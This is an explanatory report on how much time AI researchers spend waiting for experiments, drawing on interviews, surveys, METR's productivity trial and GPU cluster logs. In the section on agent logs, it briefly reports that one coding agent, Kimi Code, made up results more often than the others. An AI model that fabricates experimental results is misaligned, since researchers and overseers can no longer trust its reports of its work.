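# How much of AI researchers' time is spent waiting for experiments

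## What does it mean for a researcher to be waiting on an experiment?

Machine learning researchers can seldom work out from theory whether a new training method, dataset or model design will succeed, so they write the code, run it and look at the results. A run can take anywhere from a couple of minutes to several months, and the next step of the project often depends on the result. Few people have measured how much time AI researchers spend waiting for results, and anyone who tries must first define waiting. It could mean that a researcher has nothing to do until the result arrives, or that the project is on hold while the researcher works on something else. The second kind of delay can be large even when nobody is idle.

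People who forecast AI progress want to know how much of researchers' time goes to waiting because AI systems already do some of the thinking and coding in AI research and may come to do most of it, but the experiments would still have to run on computers. If runs take up half of a project's duration and can't be shortened, even instant thinking and coding would only double the project's speed, an example of Amdahl's law. Interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined a company with vastly more thinking power, and most of them named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. One reason, given in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), is that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that parts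 of the computation cannot start until earlier parts have finished. Extra computers therefore allow more experiments to run at once but don't shorten any of them.

### One turn of the research cycle

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Their accounts of the work, reported in *Automation of AI R&D*, fitted a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Epoch AI's later *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the loop into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to classify the work of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence), so the scheme has at least some use inside a large AI company.

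One turn of the loop might start with a researcher's hypothesis that a language model could use sparse attention and lose little accuracy. Attention is the mechanism that relates each word of a text to the other words, and sparse attention skips most of those comparisons. To test the hypothesis, she picks an existing model, decides which scores to compare and what difference would convince her, then rewrites the attention code and gets it to work. She submits the experiment to a cluster of shared computers, where it waits in a queue until enough chips are free. The computers then fine-tune the altered model (train it further from its existing state) and test it. She compares its scores with those of the original and decides what to try next.

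Owen showed his interviewees a task nearly identical to this one and asked how much of their work an AI system would take over if it could do that task. The example is realistic, since one interviewee recalls spending at least a month on variants of sparse attention in Owen's shorter write-up, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024).

The loop also contains smaller debugging loops. If the altered model produces nonsense, the researcher has to guess at the cause, devise a quick test, run it and read the output before answering the original question. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. These rounds often need short runs of their own, so one item in a project plan, such as "test sparse attention", can involve a dozen waits of very different lengths.

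### Between starting a run and knowing the result

A run is one execution of an experiment on computers, such as training a model or testing one. Its run time is the time from its start to its result. To a first approximation,

run time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip),

and both the computation and the number of chips vary enormously. A check on a small model may occupy one chip for a few minutes. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, use that run as a yardstick for their own 800-GPU cluster in Japan and put it at 1.08 million hours of computing. One GPU would have needed more than 120 years.

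The cluster's records come from a single project, which adapted existing language models for medical use between December 2024 and March 2025. Most runs ended within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 machines, each with eight GPUs, lasted more than a week.

Researchers with chips to spare can shorten a run by adding them, but the gains shrink because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, and the chips have to exchange data as they go. On a standard fine-tuning benchmark, Konishi and colleagues cut the time from 28.44 minutes on 8 GPUs to 1.26 minutes on 768, so 96 times the hardware made the run about 23 times faster. The benchmark's organisers have not verified these timings. Trammell's point about serial depth is therefore too strong if one takes it to mean that more chips never shorten a run.

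*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports a median run time of two minutes on two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory over six months of 2023, with fewer than 5% of runs lasting over a day. Most of the runs were tests of models, and around 40% of all runs failed, many of them soon after they started. Researchers there could still have waited a long time, because a few long runs can account for most of the total run time. For example, 99 runs of two minutes add up to 3.3 hours, and one three-day run adds another 72.

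That median also leaves out queue time, the time a run waits for free computers before it starts. Queue time depends on what everybody else is running and whose work the organisation puts first. In Shanghai, tests of models were the smallest and shortest runs but queued longest, because the laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Microsoft's records show the more usual pattern, in which larger runs queue longer. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) reports that in one group's share of the company's cluster, a quarter of the runs on more than four GPUs queued for at least ten minutes, compared with a tenth of the runs on a single GPU. A ten-minute queue adds little to a week-long run, but it is most of the delay for somebody debugging with two-minute runs.

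Watching a run is a different case because it is work. Epoch AI lists monitoring as a separate task, in which people follow a run in progress, catch problems and correct them. Konishi and colleagues describe a common form of monitoring, in which practitioners set the maximum length of a training run high, follow the loss curve (a plot of the model's error as training proceeds) and cancel the run once it has stopped improving. Runs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the GPU time in the study's records. People therefore partly decide how long a run lasts, and watching more closely could sometimes shorten it.

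Large training runs need more tending than that. In the spring of 2023, the Shanghai developers took turns on call and restarted failed runs by hand, even at night. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes similar work in the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model whose team had 1,024 GPUs and three months to train it. Someone was continually removing faulty machines and resuming the run. But researchers with small experiments barely mentioned this work to Owen. Software can do some of it. *Machine Learning Productivity Hacks*, a researcher's blog post, describes a script that scans each run's logs and sends an alert when a run breaks, and OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs grew notably between January and August 2026.

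Finally, a result may be ready before anyone reads it. Suppose a researcher starts a twelve-hour run at five in the afternoon and returns to her desk at nine the next morning. The run ends at five in the morning, so the result goes unread for four hours. A colleague in another time zone or an AI system that works through the night would remove that delay, but faster chips or quicker thinking during the day would not. The software company Red Hat gives a hypothetical example of a worse case, in which an engineer submits a 40-hour run before the weekend, the model stops learning on Friday night, and she finds out on Monday.

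### Three ways to count the same week

With these delays apart, there are three fractions that people might mean by "the share of time spent waiting".

The idle share is the fraction of a person's working hours in which they can do nothing useful until a result arrives. The elapsed waiting share is the fraction of a project's calendar time in which its next step depends on an unfinished run, regardless of what the researcher does in the meantime. This includes time the run spends in the queue. The serial fraction is the fraction of the project's current duration that would remain if all human thinking and coding took no time.

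In a simple example, a project lasts one working week, with each day counted as one unit and nights ignored. Its experiment runs from the end of Monday to the end of Thursday.

| Day | What happens | Researcher idle? | Project waiting on the run? | Would the day remain if thinking and coding took no time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She designs and codes the experiment | No | No | No |
| Tuesday | The run is under way; she writes the code to analyse its result | No | No | Yes |
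| Wednesday | The run is under way; she works on another project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday | The run is under way; she has nothing useful left to do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | She analyses the result and picks the next experiment | No | No | No |
| Share of the week | | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Tuesday counts toward the serial fraction but not the elapsed waiting share. The run isn't holding up the project that day, because the next step is to write the analysis code, which needs no result. But the run would still last three days if there were no code to write. If asked how much of her week she had spent waiting, the researcher would probably say "about a day", or 20%. Using that figure as the part of the project that faster thinking cannot shorten would understate it by a factor of three.

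Idle time is also hard to report accurately. Machine Learning Mastery's *What To Do During Machine Learning Model Runs*, a tutorial with reader comments from 2015, advises people to run experiments overnight, at lunch and at weekends, and to use any unavoidable wait to think hard about the problem. One commenter admits to opening a news site and staying longer than he meant to. By the strict definition he was not idle, because he could have done something useful, but he might well say in a survey that he had been waiting.

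The fractions also miss some delays. The elapsed waiting share excludes the four unread hours in the overnight example because the run is over. The serial fraction excludes them too if the hypothetical researcher who thinks instantly is awake at five in the morning to read the results. *AI research and waiting*, a short note on a Durham University website, mentions the time developers lose while their tools install software or compile code. The elapsed waiting share excludes this time because no experiment is running, although even someone who thought infinitely fast would have to wait through it.

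The time a researcher spends waiting differs most from the time her projects spend waiting when she runs several at once. For example, a researcher might rotate among three projects, each of which needs one day of her work and then two days of running before she can continue.

| Day | She works on | Runs under way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B and C |
| 2 | B | C and A |
| 3 | C | A and B |
| 4 | A | B and C |

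She works every day, so her idle share is 0%, and a time-use diary would show no waiting. Yet each project spends two of every three days waiting on a run, an elapsed waiting share of 67%. The example is simplified in assuming that switching projects takes no time or effort, that every run takes two days, and that all three projects are worth doing. A researcher who takes on a mediocre third project just to fill the gaps isn't idle, but the wait has still led her to spend time on less valuable work.

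The serial fraction here depends on how many runs the cluster can hold at once. If her thinking and coding took no time, each project would start its next run as soon as the last one ended, and all three would need computers at the same time. If the cluster can hold three runs, every cycle shrinks from three days to two and the serial fraction is 67%, the same as the elapsed waiting share. But the table never shows more than two runs under way. If the cluster can hold only two, it is already full every day, and it completes one run a day however fast she thinks. Each project would still get a result only once every three days, with a day in the queue replacing her day of work. The serial fraction is then 100%, even though she is never idle. One of Forethought's interviewees described a company in a similar position, with a backlog of experiments already waiting for computers, and so did not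 expect an abundance of thinking to bring an enormous speed-up.

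## What do researchers say when asked how they spend their time?

The most direct way to find any of these fractions would be to ask researchers, but apparently nobody has published a survey of AI researchers that does. The available sources are a handful of interviews in which AI researchers describe their work, mostly without numbers, and some larger surveys in which data scientists and software developers divide up their time, though waiting was hardly ever on the list of answers.

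### Eight interviews about a typical day

The fullest account comes from eight interviews that Owen published in August 2024, with funding from the UK government's AI Safety Institute. He invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, finding them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models.

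Owen set aside 10 to 20 minutes of each hour-long interview to ask about the participant's work. He asked people to walk him through a typical day and then describe their main tasks in more detail. The rest of the hour went to predictions about automation and example tasks that might be used to test an AI system. He later identified recurring themes, labelled each participant's answers by theme, and went over the material again with the follow-up questions included. The interviews show what kinds of work researchers mention when they describe their day, but not how many hours each kind takes, because the interview plan had no question about hours.

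All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging were important and took a lot of time, although the more senior ones did less of this as they moved into management. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing what to test. Owen infers from their descriptions that planning takes little time compared with implementing ideas, but he says it is hard to quantify because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. Researchers may also do some of their planning while experiments run, in which case they may not think of it as a separate part of their day.

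Two interviewees gave percentages, and both figures are easy to misread. One participant said an AI agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments, such as the sparse-attention test, would save them 60% of their time. This participant had already spent a month or more on sparse attention, so the example fitted unusually well. Another participant expected to save hours or days in a project of several months. Five of the eight expected a large saving and three expected little or none. The 60% refers to the participant's own working time. The project would not finish 60% sooner, because the agent's experiments would still have to run.

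The other figure is one participant's estimate that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". If coding took up half of that person's week, debugging would take up 35% of it. The definition is also broad, covering everything between the first failure and working code, including time spent watching a test run to see whether the latest fix has helped.

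### How a list of tasks hides waiting

Owen sorted the work by the stages of the research loop, with communication and studying other work as extras. Under running experiments he lists two tasks. One is organising the training, which means getting computers allocated, writing the scripts that submit runs, and tracking down network or hardware faults. The other is monitoring runs in progress. Both tasks are active work, and the list has no entry for time when the researcher can only wait for a run to finish.

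Only two of the eight described running experiments as a separate set of tasks, and both worked on large runs. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. The other prepared batches of experiments, launched them and tried to make sure that none failed partway through because of a cluster fault. The other six may also have often waited for results, because people who are asked about their day tend to name the things they did and count the waiting as part of them.

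Suppose a researcher spends a four-hour afternoon on one bug. In each of eight rounds, she reads and edits code for 10 minutes, then starts a test run that takes 20.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading and editing code | 80 |
| Test runs | 160 |
| What she would call "debugging" | 240 |

If asked about her afternoon, she would reasonably say she had been debugging, but her project was waiting on a run for two-thirds of that time. An AI system that could read and edit code instantly would save her only 80 of the 240 minutes, unless it also needed fewer rounds to find the bug. The 70% figure for debugging could include a lot of this waiting, and so could the 60% figure.

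Longer waits go unreported for different reasons. If a run takes three hours, the researcher will probably work on something else and report those hours as writing, meetings or another project. If it runs overnight, it falls outside her working hours and she has no reason to mention it. So a task list would miss most of the elapsed waiting time even if everybody answered honestly and remembered the day perfectly, which people often don't.

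### Surveys that ask for shares of time

Some surveys do ask for percentages, but they ask data scientists rather than AI researchers. The best documented is *2020 State of Data Science*, by Anaconda, a company that distributes data analysis software. In it, 1,099 of the respondents divided the time they spent in their current job among six tasks. On average, they gave 45% to loading and cleaning data combined, 21% to visualising it, 11% to selecting models, 12% to training and scoring them, and 11% to deploying them.

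Respondents had to make their answers add up to 100%, but the list of tasks had no option for waiting, meetings or "other". Suppose someone spends 20% of her week in meetings, 10% waiting for training runs, 12% on the work of training and scoring models, and 58% on the other five tasks. If she leaves out the meetings and the waiting and scales up the rest to 100%, she'll report 17% for training and scoring. If she leaves out only the meetings and counts the waiting as training, she'll report 28%. Both answers follow the instructions, but Anaconda couldn't tell from either one how long she waited.

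A comparison with Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) suggests that the list affects the answers. The 2022 results show reporting and presentation separately, at 16%, and the share for visualisation is 13%, down from 21% two years earlier. People who made charts for a presentation in 2020 may well have counted that time as visualisation because nothing else fitted. Different people answered in the two years, so some of the drop could have other causes. The 2022 shares add up to about 93%, and the summary doesn't explain the other 7%.

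The wording of the question matters at least as much. The often-repeated claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data comes partly from a 2016 survey of about 80 data scientists by CrowdFlower, which sold a "data enrichment" platform. According to *Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data* (2016), respondents spent 60% of their time cleaning and organising data and 19% collecting it. But CrowdFlower's own heading for these figures was about what data scientists spend the *most* time doing, so the 60% could just as well be the share of respondents who named cleaning as their biggest task. When Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, asked in 2018 for percentages of a typical project, the averages were only about 11% for gathering data and 15% for cleaning it.

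A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, comes closest to asking about run time, but it mixes the person's hours with the machine's. In JetBrains' *Data Science*, most respondents spend up to 20 hours a week training models, and almost a third spend five hours or less. The answers went up to "more than 100 hours", which hardly anybody could work in a week, and JetBrains notes that the figures may include training overnight. Another edition of the survey asked for hours per month, and most data professionals answered with fewer than 20, which is less than five a week. Even a reliable figure would not show whether people watched their runs or slept through them.

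*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers, who build and maintain models in commercial products. The full list of interview questions, published in the paper, covers where ideas for experiments come from, what fraction of them are good, how models reach production and what happens when they break, but includes no question about how the engineers divide their time.

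Two studies from 2026 give some figures from after coding agents became common. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* follows a single researcher who used AI agents to write and evaluate exam questions over ten days, and divides roughly 80 hours of work among five kinds of task. In *ParallelPilot*, software developers who run several AI coding sessions at once estimated how much of their coding time they spent with no AI tools, with one AI session or with several.

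| Who answered | What they could answer | Was waiting a category? |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 data scientists (CrowdFlower, 2016) | Kinds of data work, such as cleaning and collecting | Not in the reported results |
| 1,099 data professionals (Anaconda, 2020) | Six tasks, adding up to 100% | No |
| 18 machine learning engineers (Shankar and colleagues, 2022) | Open questions, none on shares of time | No |
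| 1,966 data professionals (Anaconda, 2022) | Preparing data, visualising, reporting, work on models | Not in the reported results |
| Eight AI researchers and engineers (Owen, 2024) | An open question about a typical day, sorted into tasks afterwards | No |
| Data professionals (JetBrains) | Hours spent training models | Mixed in with training |
| One researcher (*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, 2026) | Five kinds of research task | No |
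| Software developers (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) | Coding time with no AI, one session or several | No |

### Complaints about delay

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers without asking about time, yet six complained that it took too long to find out whether an idea worked. At one company, trying out a new feature for a model took more than three months. Much of this delay had little to do with computing, because companies released a change to a small fraction of users and watched what happened before widening the release. Another engineer had to wait at least two weeks to learn how well a model was doing, because the correct answers took that long to arrive.

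The engineers also disagreed with the idea of always filling a wait with more experiments. One criticised "keeping GPUs warm", the urge to have every available chip running something, because it left too little thought for which experiment was worth running. Another became more productive after switching from testing about five ideas in parallel to taking one idea a week. Four engineers found managing many experiments at once too much of a mental burden. Shankar and colleagues conclude that developers' time and energy limit the work more than computing power does.

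If that holds for AI research too, a researcher with a low idle share may progress more slowly than a colleague who runs one well-chosen experiment and waits for it. However, these engineers worked on commercial products in 2021 and 2022, and the only retraining time mentioned in the interviews is three to four hours. Someone whose run takes three weeks can't sensibly sit idle until it finishes.

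### Who answers, and what they can disclose

The large surveys have thousands of respondents, but few of them are AI researchers. In 2020, Anaconda recruited through social media and its own email list and offered entry to a prize draw. It used similar methods for its *2021 State of Data Science Report* (2021) and *7th Annual State of Data Science Report* (2024). This favours people who use Anaconda's software and are willing to fill in a survey about it. The company acknowledged in 2020 that the sample helped explain why its own product came out as the most popular platform.

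The 2024 report also shows that its respondents work differently from an AI company's research team. Among the data science practitioners, 38% did most of their model development and training on a laptop, 21% on a desktop computer or workstation, and only 19% in the cloud. Many respondents to such surveys may not train models at all. In one edition of its survey, JetBrains found that about 40% of all respondents trained models, as did just over 60% of those whose main activity was data work. Averaging over everybody will make training, and any waiting for it, look like a small part of the job. A larger sample of similar people would make that average more precise, but no more informative about somebody who trains language models on a thousand GPUs.

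Owen's sample has the right people but only eight of them. Even if he had drawn them at random, a result of two out of eight would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65%. He didn't, and people whom an interviewer already knows, or whom those people recommend, may share an employer, a research area or an outlook. The average also depends on the mix of people in the sample, such as how many are graduate students. If four people with large runs waited for 40% of their time and four with small runs waited for 5%, the average would be 22.5%, which isn't close to the share for any of them.

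Interviewers usually defend small samples by pointing to saturation, the stage at which new interviews stop producing new themes. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, the 2024 version of the engineers' study, reached saturation by the 16th interview. Saturation is a reasonable sign that the interviewers have heard the main kinds of answer, but it doesn't show what fraction of engineers would give each one, let alone how many hours a week they wait.

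Confidentiality makes the numbers harder to get, even from the right person. Shankar and colleagues kept no audio or video and removed identifying details from the transcripts, but most participants still couldn't say exactly how long their companies' staged releases lasted, for privacy reasons. Researchers at a leading AI company would probably be at least as cautious about saying how long their runs take and how many chips they get, since competitors could learn a lot from both.

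### After coding agents

Owen's interviews describe AI research as it was in 2024, when most of his participants thought of AI help as a better autocomplete for code. Six of the eight expected AI mostly to assist them over the next five years, without fully automating any significant task. The data science surveys that give percentages are older still. All of these sources are now out of date as measurements of how people divide their time, although researchers still follow the basic loop of writing code, running it and reading the result.

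The work inside that loop has changed a lot since then. Three of the developers in *ParallelPilot* spent 80% to 100% of their coding time running several AI sessions in parallel. Participants often started a second session because they were waiting for the first, or for a build or test. One participant, not among those three, said that this made the job feel like full-time coding again. The participants were software developers rather than AI researchers, but the same habit would reduce the share of time spent idle on a research project without shortening the runs.

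*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* describes a project in which a single researcher had AI agents write all the exam questions and still worked about 80 hours in ten days. The researcher spent 52.5% of that time, or about 42 hours, building and operating the pipeline that the agents ran in, 15% designing the evaluation and analysing its results, and 10% framing the question. Like "debugging" in 2024, "operating the pipeline" could include any amount of time spent waiting for a process to finish. These figures are also one person's approximate record of an unusual project, so they are weak evidence about other researchers.

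Coding agents have also made "waiting" more ambiguous. A researcher today might wait ten minutes for an agent to write an experiment and then two hours for it to run. Better AI systems could shorten the first wait, because the agent is doing cognitive labour, but faster thinking alone would not shorten the second. A 2026 survey of how much of the week researchers spend waiting would have to separate the two, or it would overstate how much of the work faster thinking can't speed up.

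Some researchers have measured waiting as a separate category, though not in a survey of AI researchers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, labelled recordings of programmers' screens and distinguished waiting on AI from being idle. In a later survey about AI use, METR (2026) cites this study as a reason to distrust self-reports, because people had overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies use software to classify what is on researchers' screens, with categories for prompting AI systems, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour, but it reports no results from a company that has tried this.

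AI agents that do research leave logs, so their use of time can be measured without asking them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents each spent most of their time on experiments, with totals of 13.0 hours for Claude Code, 6.8 for Codex and 4.1 for Kimi Code. The "experiments" stage combines writing code and running it. Kimi Code's short total doesn't indicate efficiency, since it made up results more often than the others and didn't use all the computing available to it.

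*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for the time agents spend waiting for training runs they started. Waiting, submitting results and grading them together took up between 35% and 95% of elapsed time, depending on the agent and the task. In one comparison, the figure was 66% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Kimi K3. These percentages don't apply to human researchers, because they include grading and because an agent that writes in minutes what would take a person a day will spend a larger share of the project waiting, even if the runs are equally long.

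## What do direct records of work and of computing jobs show?

Survey answers depend on how well people judge their own working time. METR's trial with open-source programmers compared what they believed about their time with what METR measured. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The AI tools were those available from February to June 2025.

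*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* gives these results:

| Who estimated the effect of allowing AI | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The programmers, before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers, at the end of the study | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

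The programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves. In a post about communicating its findings, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows programmers down.

The slowdown may be out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR warns that the real time saving could be much higher, because some programmers and tasks never entered the experiment. One participant in the first trial had said they probably wouldn't join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

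METR's main measurement in the trial was itself a self-report, because the programmers noted after each task how long they had worked on it. METR checked these notes against the length of the screen recordings and got nearly the same slowdown on the same tasks, 24% from the notes and 25% from the recordings, so the trial doesn't show that people can't report their own time. The programmers also had some idea of which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They mainly misjudged how long the work would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw.

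The check compares ratios rather than hours, so it misses errors that inflate every task by the same proportion. Someone who overstates every task by a fifth, reporting 120 minutes instead of 100 without AI and 150 instead of 125 with it, still reports the correct slowdown of 25%. The trial therefore shows that task-by-task notes were good enough for comparing two conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the hours themselves were right.

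A survey question about waiting could resemble either kind of judgement. "How long did you wait for that run?", asked the same day, is close to the programmers' notes. "How much faster would your project go if an AI system wrote the code?" is close to the estimates the programmers got wrong. The interviewee who told Owen that an AI agent would save 60% of their time was answering a question of this kind. "What share of last month did you spend waiting?" falls in between, because it is about real events but requires the researcher to add up perhaps hundreds of gaps, most of them too dull to remember.

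### Waiting on a screen recording

The screen recordings don't rely on programmers' memory. People labelled the activity in 143 hours of recordings, using 27 categories and marking times to within about ten seconds. METR then dropped recordings that were badly broken, that showed cheating, or whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the programmer reported. That left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

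Labellers marked when a programmer was waiting for an AI system's output or for code to compile. Another label covered both running the automatic checks that a project applies to new code and waiting for them to finish. Separate labels covered programmers who seemed to have left the computer, were doing something unrelated such as watching a video, or appeared to be thinking about what to do next.

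When the programmers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output, or roughly five minutes of a two-hour task. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than when they worked without AI. One programmer said he spent these waits on Twitter, and another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Time on Twitter is hard to label because it could reasonably count as waiting or as unrelated activity. Thinking is even harder to label, because someone working out the next step while a test runs looks much the same on a recording as someone just waiting for the test.

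The 4% measures time spent waiting for an AI system to write code on short programming tasks, so it also can't be used to estimate how long AI researchers wait for experiments. METR had asked the programmers to split up any task that would take longer than about two hours, so the figure could not include the wait for a week-long training run.

METR also told the programmers to count only the time they were actively working. If a finished change sat for three days until a colleague reviewed it, and the programmer then spent 20 minutes on corrections, the programmer was to report 20 minutes for that stage. This was sensible for a study of how much work a task takes, but even a careful record of working time can leave out three days in which the task made no progress.

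### What the computing clusters recorded

The other kind of record comes from the software that allocates a cluster's chips, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The software logs when each job is submitted, when it starts and when it ends. A job is one submission to the cluster, usually a single run. Queue time is the time from submission to start, and run time is the time from start to end.

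Three published studies use logs from large organisations that do AI research. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* covers Microsoft's Philly cluster, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* covers two clusters, Seren and Kalos, in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme data centre. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two clusters at Meta. In the table, "GPU time" means the number of GPUs multiplied by the run time.

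| | Microsoft (Philly) | Shanghai AI Laboratory (Acme) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 2017 | March to August 2023 | 11 months in 2023 and 2024 |
| Jobs | 96,260 | About 684,000 that used GPUs | About 4 million |
| Run time | Minutes to weeks; about 0.5% over a week | Median two minutes; fewer than 5% over a day | Seven days at most per job |
| Queue time | In one group's share, at least ten minutes for 10% of single-GPU jobs and 25% of those on more than four GPUs | Longest for tests of models, although these were the shortest jobs | Included in a combined measure, described below |
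| Where the GPU time went | 55% to jobs that failed or that users stopped | In Kalos, 94.0% to pretraining, which was 3.2% of jobs | Under 10% to jobs smaller than one eight-GPU server, which were over 90% of jobs |

The average job at Microsoft in 2017 ran 12.8 times as long as the average job in Shanghai six years later, but this difference may overstate how much sooner researchers now get their results. The Shanghai study suggests four reasons for the difference: faster chips, more chips per job, many small jobs such as tests of models, and a high rate of failure. Faster chips and more chips per job give researchers results sooner, but small jobs and failures can lower the average without shortening anyone's wait. For example, if a laboratory adds a thousand two-minute tests to its usual training runs, its average job becomes much shorter while the wait for each training run stays the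 same.

Queue times depend on how a cluster allocates its chips as well as on how many it has. At Microsoft, about 80% of multi-GPU jobs' queuing time was due to fragmentation, meaning that enough chips were free but they were scattered over too many servers. With two-thirds of the cluster's GPUs in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. The scheduler tried for two or three minutes to find chips close together. If it failed, it released any it had collected and tried again two minutes later. After repeated failures, it accepted chips that were further apart.

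A job that starts sooner because it accepts GPUs on different servers can take longer to run. In a test with two GPUs and an image-recognition model, Microsoft's researchers processed 114.8 images a second when both GPUs were on one server and 98.0 when they were on two. With other jobs running on those two servers, the rate fell to about 75. At these rates, a training run that takes ten hours on one server would take nearly 12 hours on two, or about 15 if other jobs were running on them. A researcher who queued for an hour to use one server would therefore get her result sooner than if she had started immediately on two. Because a shorter wait can lead to a longer run, people don't necessarily get results quickly on a cluster with short queues.

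At Meta, the log divides long runs into pieces. No job could last more than seven days, and the cluster could take the chips from a low-priority job after two hours and give them to a more important one. A training run that needs three weeks of computing thus appears as at least three jobs, and anyone who reads run times straight from the log will underestimate it. Kokolis and colleagues deal with this by joining the jobs that belong to the same piece of training. They then calculate what they call the effective training time ratio:

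ratio = R ÷ (Q + R + U),

where R is the time spent on productive computing, Q is the time in the queue, and U is time lost on things like restarting after a fault, repeating unsaved work and saving progress. For the highest-priority training on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, the ratio was around 0.9. This assumes that saving and restarting each take five minutes and that the saves come at the best intervals. At that ratio, nine days of computing take ten days on the calendar.

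This is one of the few published figures that combine queue time and run time, but it describes the work that Meta most wanted to finish. In one case, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, which pushed low-priority jobs off their GPUs 548 times. Some of the people running those jobs presumably waited longer because someone else's job kept failing.

The newest detailed log, from the Japanese SAKURAONE cluster, ends in March 2025, so none of the detailed logs covers 2026, when coding agents can start runs at any hour. The agents have probably added many short tests, which would reduce the median run time further, but this is a guess without newer logs.

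### The average job and the average hour

Most jobs in these logs are short, but a few large jobs use most of the computing time. A hypothetical researcher who starts 100 runs in a month illustrates how this affects an average.

| Kind of run | Number | Length of each | GPUs for each | Total run time | Total GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90 | 2 minutes | 1 | 3 hours | 3 GPU-hours |
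| Small training runs | 9 | 3 hours | 8 | 27 hours | 216 GPU-hours |
| Large training run | 1 | 70 hours | 256 | 70 hours | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| All | 100 | | | 100 hours | 18,139 GPU-hours |

The median run takes two minutes and the mean is one hour. But if someone picks an hour of run time at random, there is a 70% chance that it belongs to the 70-hour run. The average length of the run behind a randomly chosen moment is the sum of the squared run times divided by the sum of the run times:

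(90 × (1/30)² + 9 × 3² + 1 × 70²) ÷ 100 ≈ 49.8 hours.

The length of a "typical" run in this log therefore depends on the measure used. The median run lasts two minutes and the mean is one hour, but a typical hour of computing belongs to a run that lasts two days.

GPU time is even more lopsided, because the large run accounts for 98.8% of it. GPU time matters to whoever pays for the chips, but it doesn't measure waiting, since a person waits just as long for a one-hour run on 256 GPUs as on one. Pretraining's 94% of GPU time in Kalos therefore doesn't mean that pretraining caused 94% of the waiting there. But a whole team may be waiting for a single pretraining run, which appears only once in the log.

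The researcher's idle time would be divided differently again. Suppose she sits through every test and runs out of useful work for 20 minutes during each small training run and for two hours during the large one. She is then idle for eight hours in the month: three during tests, three during small training runs and two during the large run. Tests make up 3% of her run time but 37.5% of her idle time. Her idle time can't be worked out from the table because it depends on how she fills each wait.

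Adding up the times in a log can also count the same delay many times. In Shanghai, people usually submitted tests of models in batches. If someone submits 60 two-minute tests to ten free GPUs, the tests run ten at a time and all finish within 12 minutes. The log contains 120 minutes of run time and 300 minutes of queue time, a total of seven hours, but the person waited 12 minutes. An analyst would have to add up the periods when at least one test was unfinished, counting each period once.

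### What a job log leaves out

Even after this correction, a log doesn't show whether anyone needed the result. Users at Microsoft stopped 13.5% of jobs before they finished, and these jobs used 38% of the GPU time. A user might have stopped a job because she had seen enough to make a decision, because she had found a bug, or because her plans had changed. If her plans had changed, the job may have run for days with nobody waiting for it.

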